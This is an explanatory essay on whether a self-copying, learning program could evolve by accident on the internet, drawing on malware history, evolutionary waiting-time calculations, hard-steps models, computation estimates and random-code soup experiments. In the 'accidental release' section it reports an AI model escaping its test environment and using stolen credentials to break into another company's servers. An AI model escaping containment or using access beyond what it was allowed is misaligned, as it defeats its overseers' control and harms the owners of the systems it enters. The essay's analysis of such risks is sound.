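# Could a self-propagating, learning program arise by accident on the internet?

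## The question and the steps an accident would have to take

Some computer programs copy themselves from machine to machine, and others improve with experience. People have long worried that a program that does both might arise on the internet by accident, resist deletion, and keep learning until it matched or surpassed human intelligence. Such a program is popularly called Skynet, after the artificial intelligence (AI) in the *Terminator* films. The usual reply comes from evolutionary biology. If nobody designs the program, only blind evolution (variation and selection with nobody choosing the changes or the survivors) could produce it, and sceptics say blind evolution needs far more time than the internet has had. Blind evolution also does not favour intelligence in particular, since bacteria thrive without it.

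Skynet is an odd example of this idea because it is built on purpose. In the first film, from 1984, a company called Cyberdyne Systems builds it to run American strategic defence, and only what it becomes is accidental. *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) quotes the line from the second film that Skynet "begins to learn at a geometric rate". It goes online on August 4, 1997 and is self-aware by August 29. The third film comes closer to the worry. A military software developer still writes Skynet, but it spreads over the internet disguised as a computer virus, and the heroes who set out to destroy its core find that it has none, because it now runs on thousands of servers.

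### Programs that copy and programs that learn

A self-replicator is a program that produces a working copy of itself when it runs. To do this, it only has to find its own code in memory or on disk and write that code somewhere a computer will later run it. Outside laboratories, the familiar self-replicators are malware (hostile software). A virus spreads by attaching itself to other programs and runs whenever they do. A worm spreads between machines on its own, without a host program.

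Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, describe how a virus of their day spread. A friend hands over an infected floppy disk, the virus copies itself into the computer, and from there it copies itself onto every disk the owner inserts afterwards. They also mention the program that brought computing at many universities and national laboratories to a standstill in autumn 1988. They call it a virus, though by the usual definition it was a worm. Ackley (2000) remarks that people can argue about the status of a simulated forest fire, but a computer virus is as real as the programs and files it infects.

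Programmers do not give a learning program all its rules in advance. Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?* explains that the software sifts large amounts of information and finds the rules, or lets people guide it towards them. For example, nobody has to give a spam filter a list of suspicious words, because it counts which words turn up in the messages that users throw away. Learning does not by itself give a program general intelligence, which is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, as humans do. A spam filter could improve for a century and still only filter spam. Nor does the ability to copy itself give a program the ability to learn, since a worm can spread around the world without learning anything.

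### How people have put the claim

The idea is older than computers. In 1863 Samuel Butler, watching machines become smaller and begin to communicate, predicted that nature's intelligence would one day reclaim what humans had built. George Dyson reused Butler's title for a 1997 book, and he regards the World Wide Web as a sentient being, according to Edge's *Darwin Among the Machines*. That view does not explain how a network would acquire a mind.

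Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, devoted a chapter of *Mind Children* (1988) to programs that run out of control in computers. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for the New Yorker, describes the book's main argument: people will build robots that "mature into entities as complex as ourselves", and DNA will lose the evolutionary race to them. Moravec therefore expects humanity's successors to be mostly built on purpose.

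The sentence that best fits the popular idea comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) lists several routes to intelligence beyond the human level, and one is that large computer networks "(and their associated users)" may "wake up". The users matter because Vinge treats the internet as a form of intelligence amplification, the extension of human minds by machines, and his network contains "millions of humanly intelligent agents (ourselves)". Since people already supply the intelligence, nothing in the network has to copy itself or evolve blindly. Vinge does expect the decisive event to surprise people, but he imagines it happening in a laboratory, among researchers who "were just tweaking some parameters".

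Porter (2006), a computer scientist, makes the full claim more directly in *Warnings of a Dark Future*. He predicts software entities that float around the internet as viruses do, and asks how anyone will stop them once they "begin to exhibit intelligence" and can evolve and learn. In his example, a dormant virus sits on most of the world's computers, slowing each one so slightly that its owner has little reason to remove it. A "master process" elsewhere on the network can order the virus to wipe the disks. Porter supposes that somebody designed the master process with a goal in mind, so his example doesn't show how its most dangerous component could arise by accident.

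The writer in Scientific American describes the internet as a huge construction site, with about 15 billion active connections at the time of writing, full of algorithms meant to find structure in data. Without a designer, something like a strong AI might emerge from it "and swamp the internet ecosystem in fractions of a second", then perhaps stall because it had nothing to live on. The writer admits to not knowing whether this could happen and says nobody else knows either. It is hard to believe that a program could spread that fast. Light in optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world, so half a second allows five such trips in sequence. A program could go through many generations inside a single computer in that time, but hardly across the internet.

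A more modest version appeared in 2018 in the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds*, where the diplomat Joelle Jenny sets out a scenario she had contributed to that year's Global Risks Report. Her weeds begin as useful general-purpose software that optimises computer processes. People then allow the software to work across several domains, hide from antivirus programs, copy itself, move around in search of data, and finally rewrite parts of itself. The programs now replicate with variations, so they evolve without any malicious intent. Jenny distinguishes this from genetic algorithms, which apply evolutionary principles to one narrow, directed task. Her weeds choke the internet by using up memory and bandwidth, and they don't need general intelligence to do so. The weak point is her claim that people would "inevitably" let the software modify itself. Each step is somebody's choice, and engineers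 could decline to take it.

### What natural selection needs

Jenny is right that evolution needs no intent. It needs copying, heritable variation (differences that copies pass on to their own copies), and some effect of those differences on how many copies survive and multiply. Any feature of the environment that lets some variants leave more copies than others is a selection pressure.

Selection has a powerful effect even when the advantage is small. Suppose that 999 of a thousand copies of a worm only replace themselves each day, while one altered copy and its descendants grow in number by ten per cent a day. After a hundred days the altered line has about 13,800 members (1.1^100) and makes up 93 per cent of the population, without anyone having chosen it. The result is the same whether or not the altered copy is cleverer than the others. If its advantage came from being shorter and quicker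 to send, selection would favour short worms, and a variant with extra machinery for learning would have to gain more from learning than it lost by being longer.

Viruses and worms clearly meet the condition of copying themselves. The biologist Thomas Ray, who built an experimental world of evolving programs called Tierra, wrote that they are capable of self-replication, "but fortunately, not evolution". Farmer and Belin's explanation is that random changes almost always destroy a virus, and digital storage protects it from small disturbances anyway, so inherited differences are rare and seldom leave a program that works. They offer no measurements to support this, and they were judging the viruses of 1990. Porter still conceded in 2006 that viruses did not mutate or evolve.

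Farmer and Belin point out that computer viruses can be sorted into well-defined lineages by examining their code. *Viruses Are Good for You*, a Wired article from the 1990s, describes antivirus programs and viruses driving one another to greater sophistication, much as predators and prey do, according to Elon University's summary. But the variation in those lineages came from programmers, who read the defences and wrote code to get round them. This is evolution in a loose sense, but it provides no evidence that code improves when nobody is working on it, as the claim about an accident requires, at least in its purest form.

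### Three kinds of accident

The sources above do not all describe the same accident. It helps to sort the possibilities by how much people contribute before anything goes wrong.

In an unauthored origin, a self-replicator arises from code that nobody wrote to copy itself. For example, a faulty disk might scramble part of a file-handling program so that it copies its own code into every folder it opens, instead of copying the file it is given. The Scientific American scenario is of this kind. Farmer and Belin report a small-scale case from VENUS, a simulation in which small programs mutate and compete for memory. Primitive copying programs appeared there from random starting conditions, though the experimenters had given those conditions some structure. VENUS was a closed, highly specialised environment, and its programs could not run outside it.

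Malware drift starts later, with a virus or worm that people have written. Copying errors and selection then turn it into something they did not write. Suppose one byte of a worm changes during transmission, the worm still works, and the byte was part of the pattern antivirus software uses to recognise it. The altered copies now survive where the originals do not. Farmer and Belin expected something similar, though with more human help. They thought it likely that someone would eventually create a virus with "a robust capacity to evolve" and that it would progress far beyond its initial form.

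Accidental release starts later still, with an AI system that people have deliberately made capable and that begins to spread through error or unforeseen behaviour. Kellman and Bahr report that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, an event nicknamed "Skynet Day". They add that the Skynet of the films is not imminent. The event illustrates how an accidental release might begin, but not a completed one, because breaking into a server is not the same as setting up a copy there. The fictional Skynet, a defence system that exceeds its purpose, is much closer to this kind of accident than to life arising in stray code. Jenny's weeds fall between malware drift and accidental release, because people supply the abilities and the rest comes from evolution.

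### The chain of steps

For stray code to end as a general intelligence, all of the following would have to happen:

1. A self-replicator exists on machines connected to the internet.
2. Its copies vary heritably, and enough of the variants still work.
3. Selection rewards learning, and after that general ability.
4. There is enough time and computation for the process to run its course.
5. Defenders do not remove it along the way.

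The whole claim depends on the third step. Vinge observes that humans can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A program that could learn in that way would no longer have to wait for lucky mutations, which until then would be its only way to improve.

Because every step has to succeed, the probabilities multiply. Give each one an even chance, purely for illustration, and the chance of all five is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3 per cent. At one chance in ten for each, the result is one in 100,000. A chain of individually plausible steps can therefore be quite implausible as a whole. The multiplication is easy to abuse, though, since anyone who wants a smaller number can split the story into more steps. The proper rule is

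$$P(\text{all five}) = P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times P(3\mid 1,2)\times P(4\mid 1,2,3)\times P(5\mid 1,2,3,4),$$

where the bar means "given that". Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already succeeded, and that can change it a great deal.

Suppose nobody knows whether the internet is friendly or hostile to evolving code, and each is equally likely. Each step has a 90 per cent chance of success in the friendly case and 10 per cent in the hostile case. On average, each step still has an even chance, but the chance of all five succeeding rises from about 3 per cent to about 30, because the conditions that favour one step also favour the others. Dependence between steps can also lower the overall chance. A program that learns probably needs more memory and processor time than one that only copies itself, and so is easier to notice. If that cut the chance of escaping the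 defenders from 50 per cent to 10, the original 3 per cent would fall to about 0.6.

The size of the internet also matters, but more for some steps than for others. If each of the 15 billion connections that Scientific American mentions had a one in ten billion chance per year of producing a self-replicator by accident, there would be 1.5 such events a year on average, and a 78 per cent chance of at least one in any given year. So a vast number of trials might make the first step close to certain even if each trial is very unlikely to succeed. It would not make selection favour intelligence, and the rest of the internet would not help a self-replicator that stops running on its first machine before it can spread.

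An unauthored origin has to take all five steps. Malware drift starts with the first already done, because somebody wrote the self-replicator, but it still has to take the other four. Accidental release skips the second and third steps, since the system can already learn and solve varied problems before it escapes. It also skips most of the fourth, since its developers have already put in the time and computation that produced those abilities, though it still needs computers to run on, which may be hard to find for a large system. It also has to copy itself, which a capable system might work out how to do without a lucky accident in its code, and its copies have to outlast people's efforts to delete them. Variation and selection could then act on those copies, but the system would already be intelligent, so the usual objection about evolutionary time hardly applies to accidental release,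 however strong it is against stray code.

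## Calculations of how long blind evolution would take

The objection about time depends on how many attempts blind evolution needs before something works and how many the internet could supply. The number available is fairly easy to estimate. The number needed depends on how working programs are distributed among useless ones, and estimates of it differ by dozens of orders of magnitude.

### Attempts needed and attempts supplied

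Suppose a fraction $p$ of all programs of some kind has the ability in question, and each attempt picks one at random. The expected number of attempts is then $1/p$. Luck spreads the actual number widely, and after exactly $1/p$ attempts the probability of at least one success is about 63 per cent. The supply of attempts is the number of copies in existence ($N$), times the probability that a new copy carries a mutation ($u$), times the number of generations ($G$). Setting supply equal to need gives the expected wait in generations:

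$$G \approx \frac{1}{N\,u\,p}$$

If a worm has a million copies that each replace themselves ten times a day, and one new copy in a thousand contains an error, it produces 10,000 altered versions a day. If the fraction of altered versions with the ability, $p$, were one in $10^{12}$, the average wait would be 100 million days, or about 274,000 years. With a billion copies, it would be 274 years. The calculation therefore cannot show that evolution is too slow without a value for $p$. Experimenters have measured $p$ for self-copying in small artificial languages, but nobody has measured it for general intelligence.

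Altering existing sequences, as evolution does, does not by itself shorten the wait for a particular sequence compared with drawing new ones at random. *Waiting for regulatory sequences to appear* models a stretch of DNA that mutates at random, one letter at a time. Starting from a given "word", the stretch takes on average $1/\pi$ mutations to return to it, where $\pi$ is the share of time it spends on that word in the long run. With four equally common letters, that is 4,096 mutations for a six-letter word and 65,536 for an eight-letter word. The odds are worse for computer code, because a byte has 256 possible values, so an exact sequence of ten bytes is one in about $10^{24}$.

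Most claims that evolution has not had enough time rest on calculations like this. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) explains that these calculations leave out selection, which preserves partial successes. In the paper's model, a player has to guess a word of $L$ letters from an alphabet of $K$. Guessing the whole word afresh each time takes $K^L$ rounds on average. If the player learns after each round which letters are right and keeps them, the average falls to roughly $K \log L$. The example in the paper uses 20,000 letters, one for each gene in a genome, and an alphabet of 40. About $10^{32,041}$ such words exist (the paper misprints the exponent as 34,040), yet the player finishes in about 390 rounds. After $r$ rounds, the chance that a given letter is still wrong is $(39/40)^r$, so the expected number of wrong letters is $20{,}000 \times (39/40)^r$, which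 drops to one at around the 390th round. A fuller formula in the paper gives about 414.

The alphabet of 40 represents each gene's chance of improving in a given year, which is about one in 40. In a population with a million births a year, each newborn carries about five new mutations in parts of the genome that matter. That is five million mutations spread over 20,000 genes, or 250 per gene, which gives the one-in-40 chance if one mutation in 10,000 is an improvement. A round is therefore a year's births, and the model rewrites the whole genome in about four centuries. This is unrealistically fast, and Wilf and Ewens concede that chance eliminates many favourable mutations before they spread. The model also assumes that every correct letter brings an advantage by itself.

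Useful mutations also take time to spread. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022) considers an innovation that needs 40 bits of new genetic information and raises the number of offspring by 20 per cent. The chance of getting all 40 bits right at once is about one in a trillion. If the change is instead split into ten 4-bit stages that each add 2 per cent, about one individual in 16 carries the improvement at the start of each stage. A 2 per cent advantage takes about 130 generations to spread from there to half the population, so ten stages take about 1,300 generations, even if the mutations took no time to appear. For large animals, that is tens of thousands of years. A worm that copied itself every hour would take 54 days, if such a series of small advantages existed for it.

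### When the wait grows exponentially

The wait therefore depends on whether partial success improves reproduction. Biologists describe this with a fitness landscape, which assigns every possible sequence a rate of reproduction. Where the landscape slopes upwards towards the goal, selection can climb it. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied what happens where it is flat. They calculated how the wait grows with the length $L$ of the sequence, and distinguished polynomial waits, which grow like a fixed power of $L$, from exponential waits, which grow by a constant factor with every added letter and soon exceed any time available.

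The target is generous, including every sequence that differs from some ideal one in at most a fraction $c$ of its positions. With 100 letters of DNA and $c = 0.1$, about $10^{18}$ sequences qualify. Outside the target, no sequence has any advantage over another, so the population drifts. The wait grows exponentially with sequence length if $c$ is below 3/4, and polynomially otherwise.

The threshold comes from counting errors. If 600 of 1,000 letters are wrong, a random mutation hits a wrong letter with probability 0.6 and corrects it in a third of those cases, so it makes progress with probability 0.2. It spoils a correct letter with probability 0.4. The sequence therefore tends to move away from the target until three quarters of its letters are wrong, as in a completely random sequence. To get much closer to the target, it would need many helpful mutations in a row, even though harmful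 ones are more likely.

The numbers are in Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, in *Detailed proofs for "The time scale of evolutionary innovation"*, the mathematical supplement. For 1,000 letters and $c = 1/2$, the expected wait is about $10^{65}$ generations, against 2,666 for $c = 3/4$. Fast-dividing bacteria have had at most about $10^{14}$ generations since life began. Running searches in parallel hardly helps, since $10^{24}$ independent populations, each with $10^{14}$ generations, would still succeed with a probability of at most $10^{-26}$. Scattering more targets about does not rescue the search either. With $m$ targets placed at random, the wait is at least

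$$\frac{e^{\,2(3/4-c)^2L}}{m}.$$

For 1,000 letters and $c = 1/2$, the numerator is about $2\times10^{54}$, so even with a trillion trillion targets, the wait would be more than $10^{30}$ generations.

A steady supply of starting sequences only a few mutations from the target makes the wait polynomial in the sequence length $L$, even when the target is narrow and the fitness landscape around it is flat. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a regeneration process and suggest that gene duplication provides it in nature. If the starting sequence is $k$ mutations away, one attempt succeeds with a probability of at least $(1/4L)^k$. Most attempts drift away from the target, but the source keeps producing new ones, and a constant multiple of $L^{k+1}$ attempts is enough. For a sequence of 1,000 letters that is two mutations away, the chance per attempt is at least one in 16 million.

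In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), the biologist Claus Wilke objects that mathematicians can construct fitness landscapes with any search time, from logarithmic to worse than exponential, and that only observation can show which kind occurs in nature. He thinks the regeneration process comes close to the tautology that evolution succeeds where the landscape allows it. He points to experiments and simulations in which complex new functions appeared within a few thousand generations, and to an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the split from chimpanzees. He is right that the theorem cannot show that biological evolution lacked time. But it does show that anyone who claims an ability could evolve in software has to find either a fitness gradient leading to it or a starting point very close to it.

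The time a blind search takes depends heavily on how many bytes of a program have to change. A program of 1,000 bytes has about 33 billion possible variants with exactly two bytes changed, and about $9\times10^{24}$ with exactly five changed. A million machines that each tested 1,000 variants a second would take 33 seconds to test all the two-byte variants and about 285 million years to test all the five-byte ones. An unauthored origin could require only a few changes, because an ordinary file-copying routine already does most of what a self-replicator has to do, and identical copies of such routines sit on vast numbers of machines. A worm also produces many near-copies of itself, which favours malware drift as long as the useful change is small. But changing two bytes of a typical worm is unlikely to make it learn, unless the change makes it run learning software that somebody has already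 written.

### The biological record and the hard steps

Earth is the only place where we know how long evolution took to produce intelligent life. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) dates the formation of the oceans to 4.4 to 4.2 billion years ago and the earliest evidence of life to between 4.1 and 3.5 billion years ago. Eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, appeared 1.9 to 1.6 billion years ago. *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* uses DNA comparisons to date the origin of animals to about 780 million years ago, though the oldest animal fossils are only about 560 million years old. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, and *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. Life therefore existed for more than 2.5 billion years before any organism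 had a brain.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life on Earth took roughly half the Sun's expected lifetime of ten billion years to evolve. He found this odd because nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the lifetime of a star. If intelligence typically took far less time than the Sun's lifetime, humans should have appeared much earlier. If it typically took about as long, that would be a remarkable coincidence. Carter preferred the remaining possibility, that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than any star lasts. It would then never evolve on almost all planets, and on the few where it did, it would usually appear late in the star's life.

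He explained the difficulty by a small number of "hard steps", each essential and each improbable within the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), in which Carter revised his count, defines such a step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". While the time $t$ is short compared with the expected wait for each step, the chance of completing one is roughly proportional to $t$, and the chance of completing $n$ of them in sequence is

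$$P \propto t^n.$$

With five hard steps, halving the available time divides the chance of completing them all by 32. The formula also implies that a planet where all $n$ steps succeed should have about $1/(n+1)$ of its total habitable time left. Carter first assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, and estimated one or two steps. Later climate models give complex life only about another billion years. If Earth's habitable period lasts 5.5 billion years, four steps would leave about 1.1 billion, which is consistent with those models. Carter later revised his estimate to five or six steps, and up to twelve are statistically compatible with the record.

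Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reversed the argument by fixing four transitions (the origin of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and using their dates to estimate how long each should take on average. They began with a prior under which every order of magnitude (factor of ten) was equally likely, and corrected for the fact that observers exist only on planets where all four happened in time. They found that the expected times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, "perhaps by many orders of magnitude". Part of this result comes from the prior, though. As the assumed waiting times go to infinity, the likelihood of the observed dates levels off at a value above zero, so the data can never rule out extremely long waits. The weight given to these waits depends on the longest wait the prior allows, and the researchers acknowledge that this bound is difficult to choose without controversy.

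The early appearance of life also does not settle whether the first step was easy. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* considers an improbable transition that competes with a faster transition to a dead end. On planets that escape the dead end, the improbable transition has to come early, so life could have appeared early even if the first step was improbable.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reject Carter's starting point that life and its environment change on unrelated timescales. They concede that the five most popular candidates (life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotes, animals and humans) look like hard steps. Each seems to have happened once, and they are spaced roughly as evenly as the model predicts, with gaps averaging 0.84 billion years. But a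 trait can look unique because the other lineages that evolved it died out, and a step can come late because the planet could not support it earlier. In their account, Earth's surface was at first uninhabitable for eukaryotes, animals and humans, and each arrived after geological change had made the surface habitable for it. Intelligence might then be a fairly probable outcome of slow planetary change. They present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

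The two accounts have different implications for software. If Carter is right, Earth was lucky that evolution took only four billion years, and a second attempt would probably take far longer. If Mills and colleagues are right, much of that time passed before the planet had suitable conditions, a delay that need not recur on a computer network. Software also doesn't need oxygen or a cell nucleus, so at least three of the five steps have no direct counterpart in it. The last step, from simple behaviour to general intelligence, does have a counterpart, but it is the step we can learn least about from a single example.

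### Why human existence is weak evidence that intelligence is easy

Blind evolution may be very unlikely to produce human-level intelligence, even though it did so on Earth. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) attributes this to an observation selection effect. It compares a universe in which most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with one in which only one in $10^{1000}$ does. In both, everyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Living on such a planet therefore seems to provide no evidence about which universe is the real one.

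Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is complete. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of their kind. All evolved observers in both universes find that their ancestors became intelligent, so the objection stands. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, one's own existence also favours hypotheses on which many observers exist. The easy universe contains about $10^{1000}$ times as many observers, so it becomes $10^{1000}$ times more probable, and almost no other evidence could outweigh that. A serious objection to this assumption is that anyone who gives any finite probability, however small, to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom treat the dispute as open, and it seems unwise to let a claim about computer worms depend on it.

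Abilities that evolved more than once are better evidence, because our existence as observers requires only that they evolved in our own ancestors. Humans and octopuses share an ancestor that lived at least 560 million years ago, a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory and tool use separately, as did crows and elephants, so complex learning was probably not very hard to evolve from that worm onwards. However, all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and evolving that ancestor may have taken extraordinary luck. The later step to human-level abilities may also have been hard, since none of the other animals reached them. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record rules out many particular ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but is still compatible with intelligence being exceedingly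 hard to evolve.

### How much computation evolution used

If one sets aside the problem of luck, the computation done by evolution can be measured as it is for computers, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point. Shulman and Bostrom count only nervous systems, since these seem most relevant to intelligence and have existed for less than a billion years. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time. If each had 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, they would have $10^{24}$ neurons in total, and multiplying by ten allows for all other animals.

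Simulating a neuron in real time takes about 1,000 FLOP per second (FLOP/s) with a very simple model and 1.2 million with a realistic electrical one. More detailed models need three or four orders of magnitude more, while models that lump neurons together need two or three orders of magnitude less. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, a billion times faster than real time, would take $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP/s.

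This is a rate, the speed a computer would need in order to finish in one year. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats the range with the same meaning. A year has about $3.2\times10^7$ seconds, so the corresponding totals are about $3\times10^{38}$ to $3\times10^{51}$ FLOP, and anyone who mistakes the rate for a total understates the work by a factor of about 30 million. The low end also looks too low. The stated inputs multiply out as

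$$10^{25}\ \text{neurons} \times 1\ \text{FLOP/s each} \times 10^{9} = 10^{34}\ \text{FLOP/s},$$

even with the full saving of three orders of magnitude for lumped models, so the published figure is a thousand times smaller than its ingredients imply. The corrected total is about $3\times10^{41}$ FLOP. That is close to the "evolution anchor" in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines, which puts the computation done by nervous systems over evolutionary history at about $10^{41}$ FLOP.

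All these figures leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings, which nature already provided. They are also based on the assumption that a single planet's history was enough. If it took a thousand planets on average to produce one success, every total would be a thousand times larger, and in the hard universe of the previous example no computer would ever be large enough.

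### The same totals on the world's computers

To turn these totals into years, take the world's installed computing power to be $10^{22}$ FLOP/s. This is an assumption for the sake of the example. It corresponds to ten million AI chips that each manage $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, or to a million copies of the K computer, the fastest supercomputer when Shulman and Bostrom wrote. A reader who prefers a figure ten times larger can divide the results by ten. At $10^{22}$ FLOP/s, all the machines together perform about $3.2\times10^{29}$ FLOP a year, and Cotra's total takes

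$$\frac{10^{41}}{3.2\times10^{29}} \approx 3.2\times10^{11}\ \text{years},$$

or roughly 23 times the age of the universe. The table gives the other estimates, first with every machine on Earth at work, then with one machine in a hundred, and finally with every machine at work on a search ten billion times more efficient than nature's.

| Estimate | Total FLOP | All machines | 1% of machines | All machines, $10^{10}$ times nature's efficiency |
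|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as published | $3\times10^{38}$ | 1 billion years | 100 billion years | 5 weeks |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | $10^{41}$ | 320 billion years | 32 trillion years | 32 years |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end recalculated | $3\times10^{41}$ | 1 trillion years | 100 trillion years | 100 years |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | $3\times10^{51}$ | $10^{22}$ years | $10^{24}$ years | 1 trillion years |

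Capturing more machines could not speed up blind evolution enough to make the accident plausible. A program could capture at most all of the world's computing power, and one that took even a hundredth of it would be hard to overlook. With a smaller share, evolution would take even longer.

Growth in computing power matters much more. Shulman and Bostrom report that commodity computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. If the world's total computing power grew at that pace without interruption, it would complete Cotra's $10^{41}$ FLOP in about 74 years instead of 320 billion. That estimate assumes the trend continues until the total is about a hundred billion times larger than today. The recalculated low end would take only about three years longer, because under exponential growth nearly all the computation happens in the last few years.

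Short digital generations don't reduce the totals, because the totals count operations. A program that copies itself in a second, where a human takes decades, uses up the same operations sooner. The totals fall only if each test of a variant takes fewer operations. Simulating a fruit fly's 100,000 neurons for a month at 1,000 FLOP/s each takes about $2.6\times10^{14}$ FLOP, while a one-minute test takes $6\times10^9$, about 43,000 times less. That would cut Cotra's 320 billion years to about seven million. But Shulman and Bostrom note that animals with shorter expected lives have less time to benefit from learning. Similarly, a worm that lives for a minute can benefit from a quicker way of sending itself, but hardly from an ability that takes days of practice.

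Counting individuals instead of operations gives short generations more weight. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that $10^{30}$ to $10^{40}$ creatures have lived on Earth. If each of the 15 billion connections mentioned earlier belonged to a machine that produced one new copy a minute, matching the lower figure would take about 130 trillion years. With a million copies per machine and a new generation every second, it would take about two million years, but the programs would have to be tiny, which would leave little room for intelligence.

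The last assumption, efficiency, is the only one that could overturn the result by itself without any growth in computing. Shulman and Bostrom say the saving over nature could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, for all anyone knows. Applied to Cotra's total, these savings would cut the time to three million years, 32 years or a millionth of a second. A range this wide cannot prove that evolving intelligence is impossible. But most of the savings they describe depend on an engineer, who can set a smooth series of intelligence tests, keep the search from getting stuck, and avoid mutations that have always proved lethal. Much of natural selection is also unrelated to intelligence, as in the contest between parasites and immune systems. A blind process on the internet would have nobody to correct this, and its programs would face a similar contest with antivirus software.

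Current AI systems show how much a directed search can reduce the computation needed. No developer can have used more computation on a system than all the world's computers could supply, which on the assumption above is about $3\times10^{29}$ FLOP a year. By choosing the goal, the learning method and the training data, people therefore produced these systems' abilities with at least eleven orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra's total. Mutation alone would not give stray code these advantages, but the code could gain some of them through chance contact with existing learning software. A self-replicator that began to run such software would not have to repeat the evolution of nervous systems, so the totals in the table would no longer apply to it. The wait would instead depend on how many changes that particular program needed before it could find, run and benefit from the software.

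## Experiments in which self-copying programs arise from random code

When success means self-copying, researchers can measure $p$, the fraction of successful programs in the waiting-time formula. They fill a computer's memory with random code, run it, and watch for a self-replicator. One usually appears within about a minute in one artificial language, but billions of executions in another have produced none. For judging whether this could happen by accident on the internet, the reasons for the difference matter more than the fact that self-copying can arise at all.

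### The Google soup

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that began with a "soup" of 131,072 ($2^{17}$) random programs, each 64 bytes long, that run on and overwrite one another. The programs were in BFF, a language the researchers adapted from a deliberately minimal one. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. They move two pointers along the memory, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and mark the start and end of a loop. The computer skips all other bytes, so any random string will run, if only for a few steps. Instructions and data share the same memory, so a program can rewrite itself while it runs.

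Each round, or epoch, has three stages:

1. The computer draws pairs of programs at random and joins each pair end to end, which gives a string of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the string from the first byte until the program ends or has read 8,192 bytes.
3. It cuts the string in the middle and returns both halves to the soup, with whatever changes they have undergone.

Nobody scores the programs, and their number never changes. Apart from rare random mutations, they change only by overwriting themselves or each other. If the first program of a pair happens to copy itself over the second, the soup contains two copies that can do the same in later epochs. One replicator from these runs is a loop that copies a byte, moves the reading pointer one place right and the writing pointer one place left, and repeats. It writes itself backwards into its neighbour, and the copy still works because the code is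 a palindrome.

The researchers compressed the whole soup to detect when copies had taken over, since thousands of copies of one string compress far more than random bytes do. By this measure, replicators took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. In one run, the researchers also labelled every byte with its origin so they could trace it. The first replicator appeared in epoch 2,354. It could not tolerate zeros, which then spread through the soup, and a new family of replicators eventually took over.

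Any replicator already present in the random starting code should have taken over quickly, but only 3 of 1,000 runs ended in a takeover within 128 epochs. That was long enough for a replicator to succeed, because when the researchers added a single handwritten one to the random soup, it took over in that time in 22 per cent of runs. It often failed because the left-hand program of a pair runs first and can destroy the one on the right. Even without mutation, and with a fixed schedule of pairings, about half of the long runs ended in a takeover. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

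### Languages where it works and one where it does not

Self-copying programs also arose in several other languages. In a version of Forth, whose instructions pass values through a stack (a last-in, first-out store), a single byte can copy itself into the neighbouring program. In almost every run, replicators took over within 1,000 epochs. The same Forth instructions produced no replicators in one continuous memory of 65,536 bytes with no boundaries between programs, although a handwritten replicator filled the whole memory. The layout of memory can therefore determine whether self-copying arises. With a different set of instructions, replicators that could spread through the continuous memory appeared after about 180 billion steps, which took a minute. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) reports that replicators also emerged from random bytes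 in a soup that favours problem-solving.

The test closest to real computers used the instruction set of the Z80, an 8-bit processor found in many early home computers. An emulator, a program that imitates a processor, ran neighbouring pairs of 16-byte programs for 256 steps. The first replicators copied themselves by pushing values onto the stack. Later ones, which used the Z80's built-in instructions for copying blocks of memory, displaced them. On the related Intel 8080, the replicators consisted of the same two bytes repeated.

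Real machine code can therefore start copying itself by chance, but the set-up made this easy. The stack began at the end of the joined pair, so anything the first program pushed onto it was written into the second. Any address outside the pair's 32 bytes wrapped round to one inside, so no program could fail by using an invalid address.

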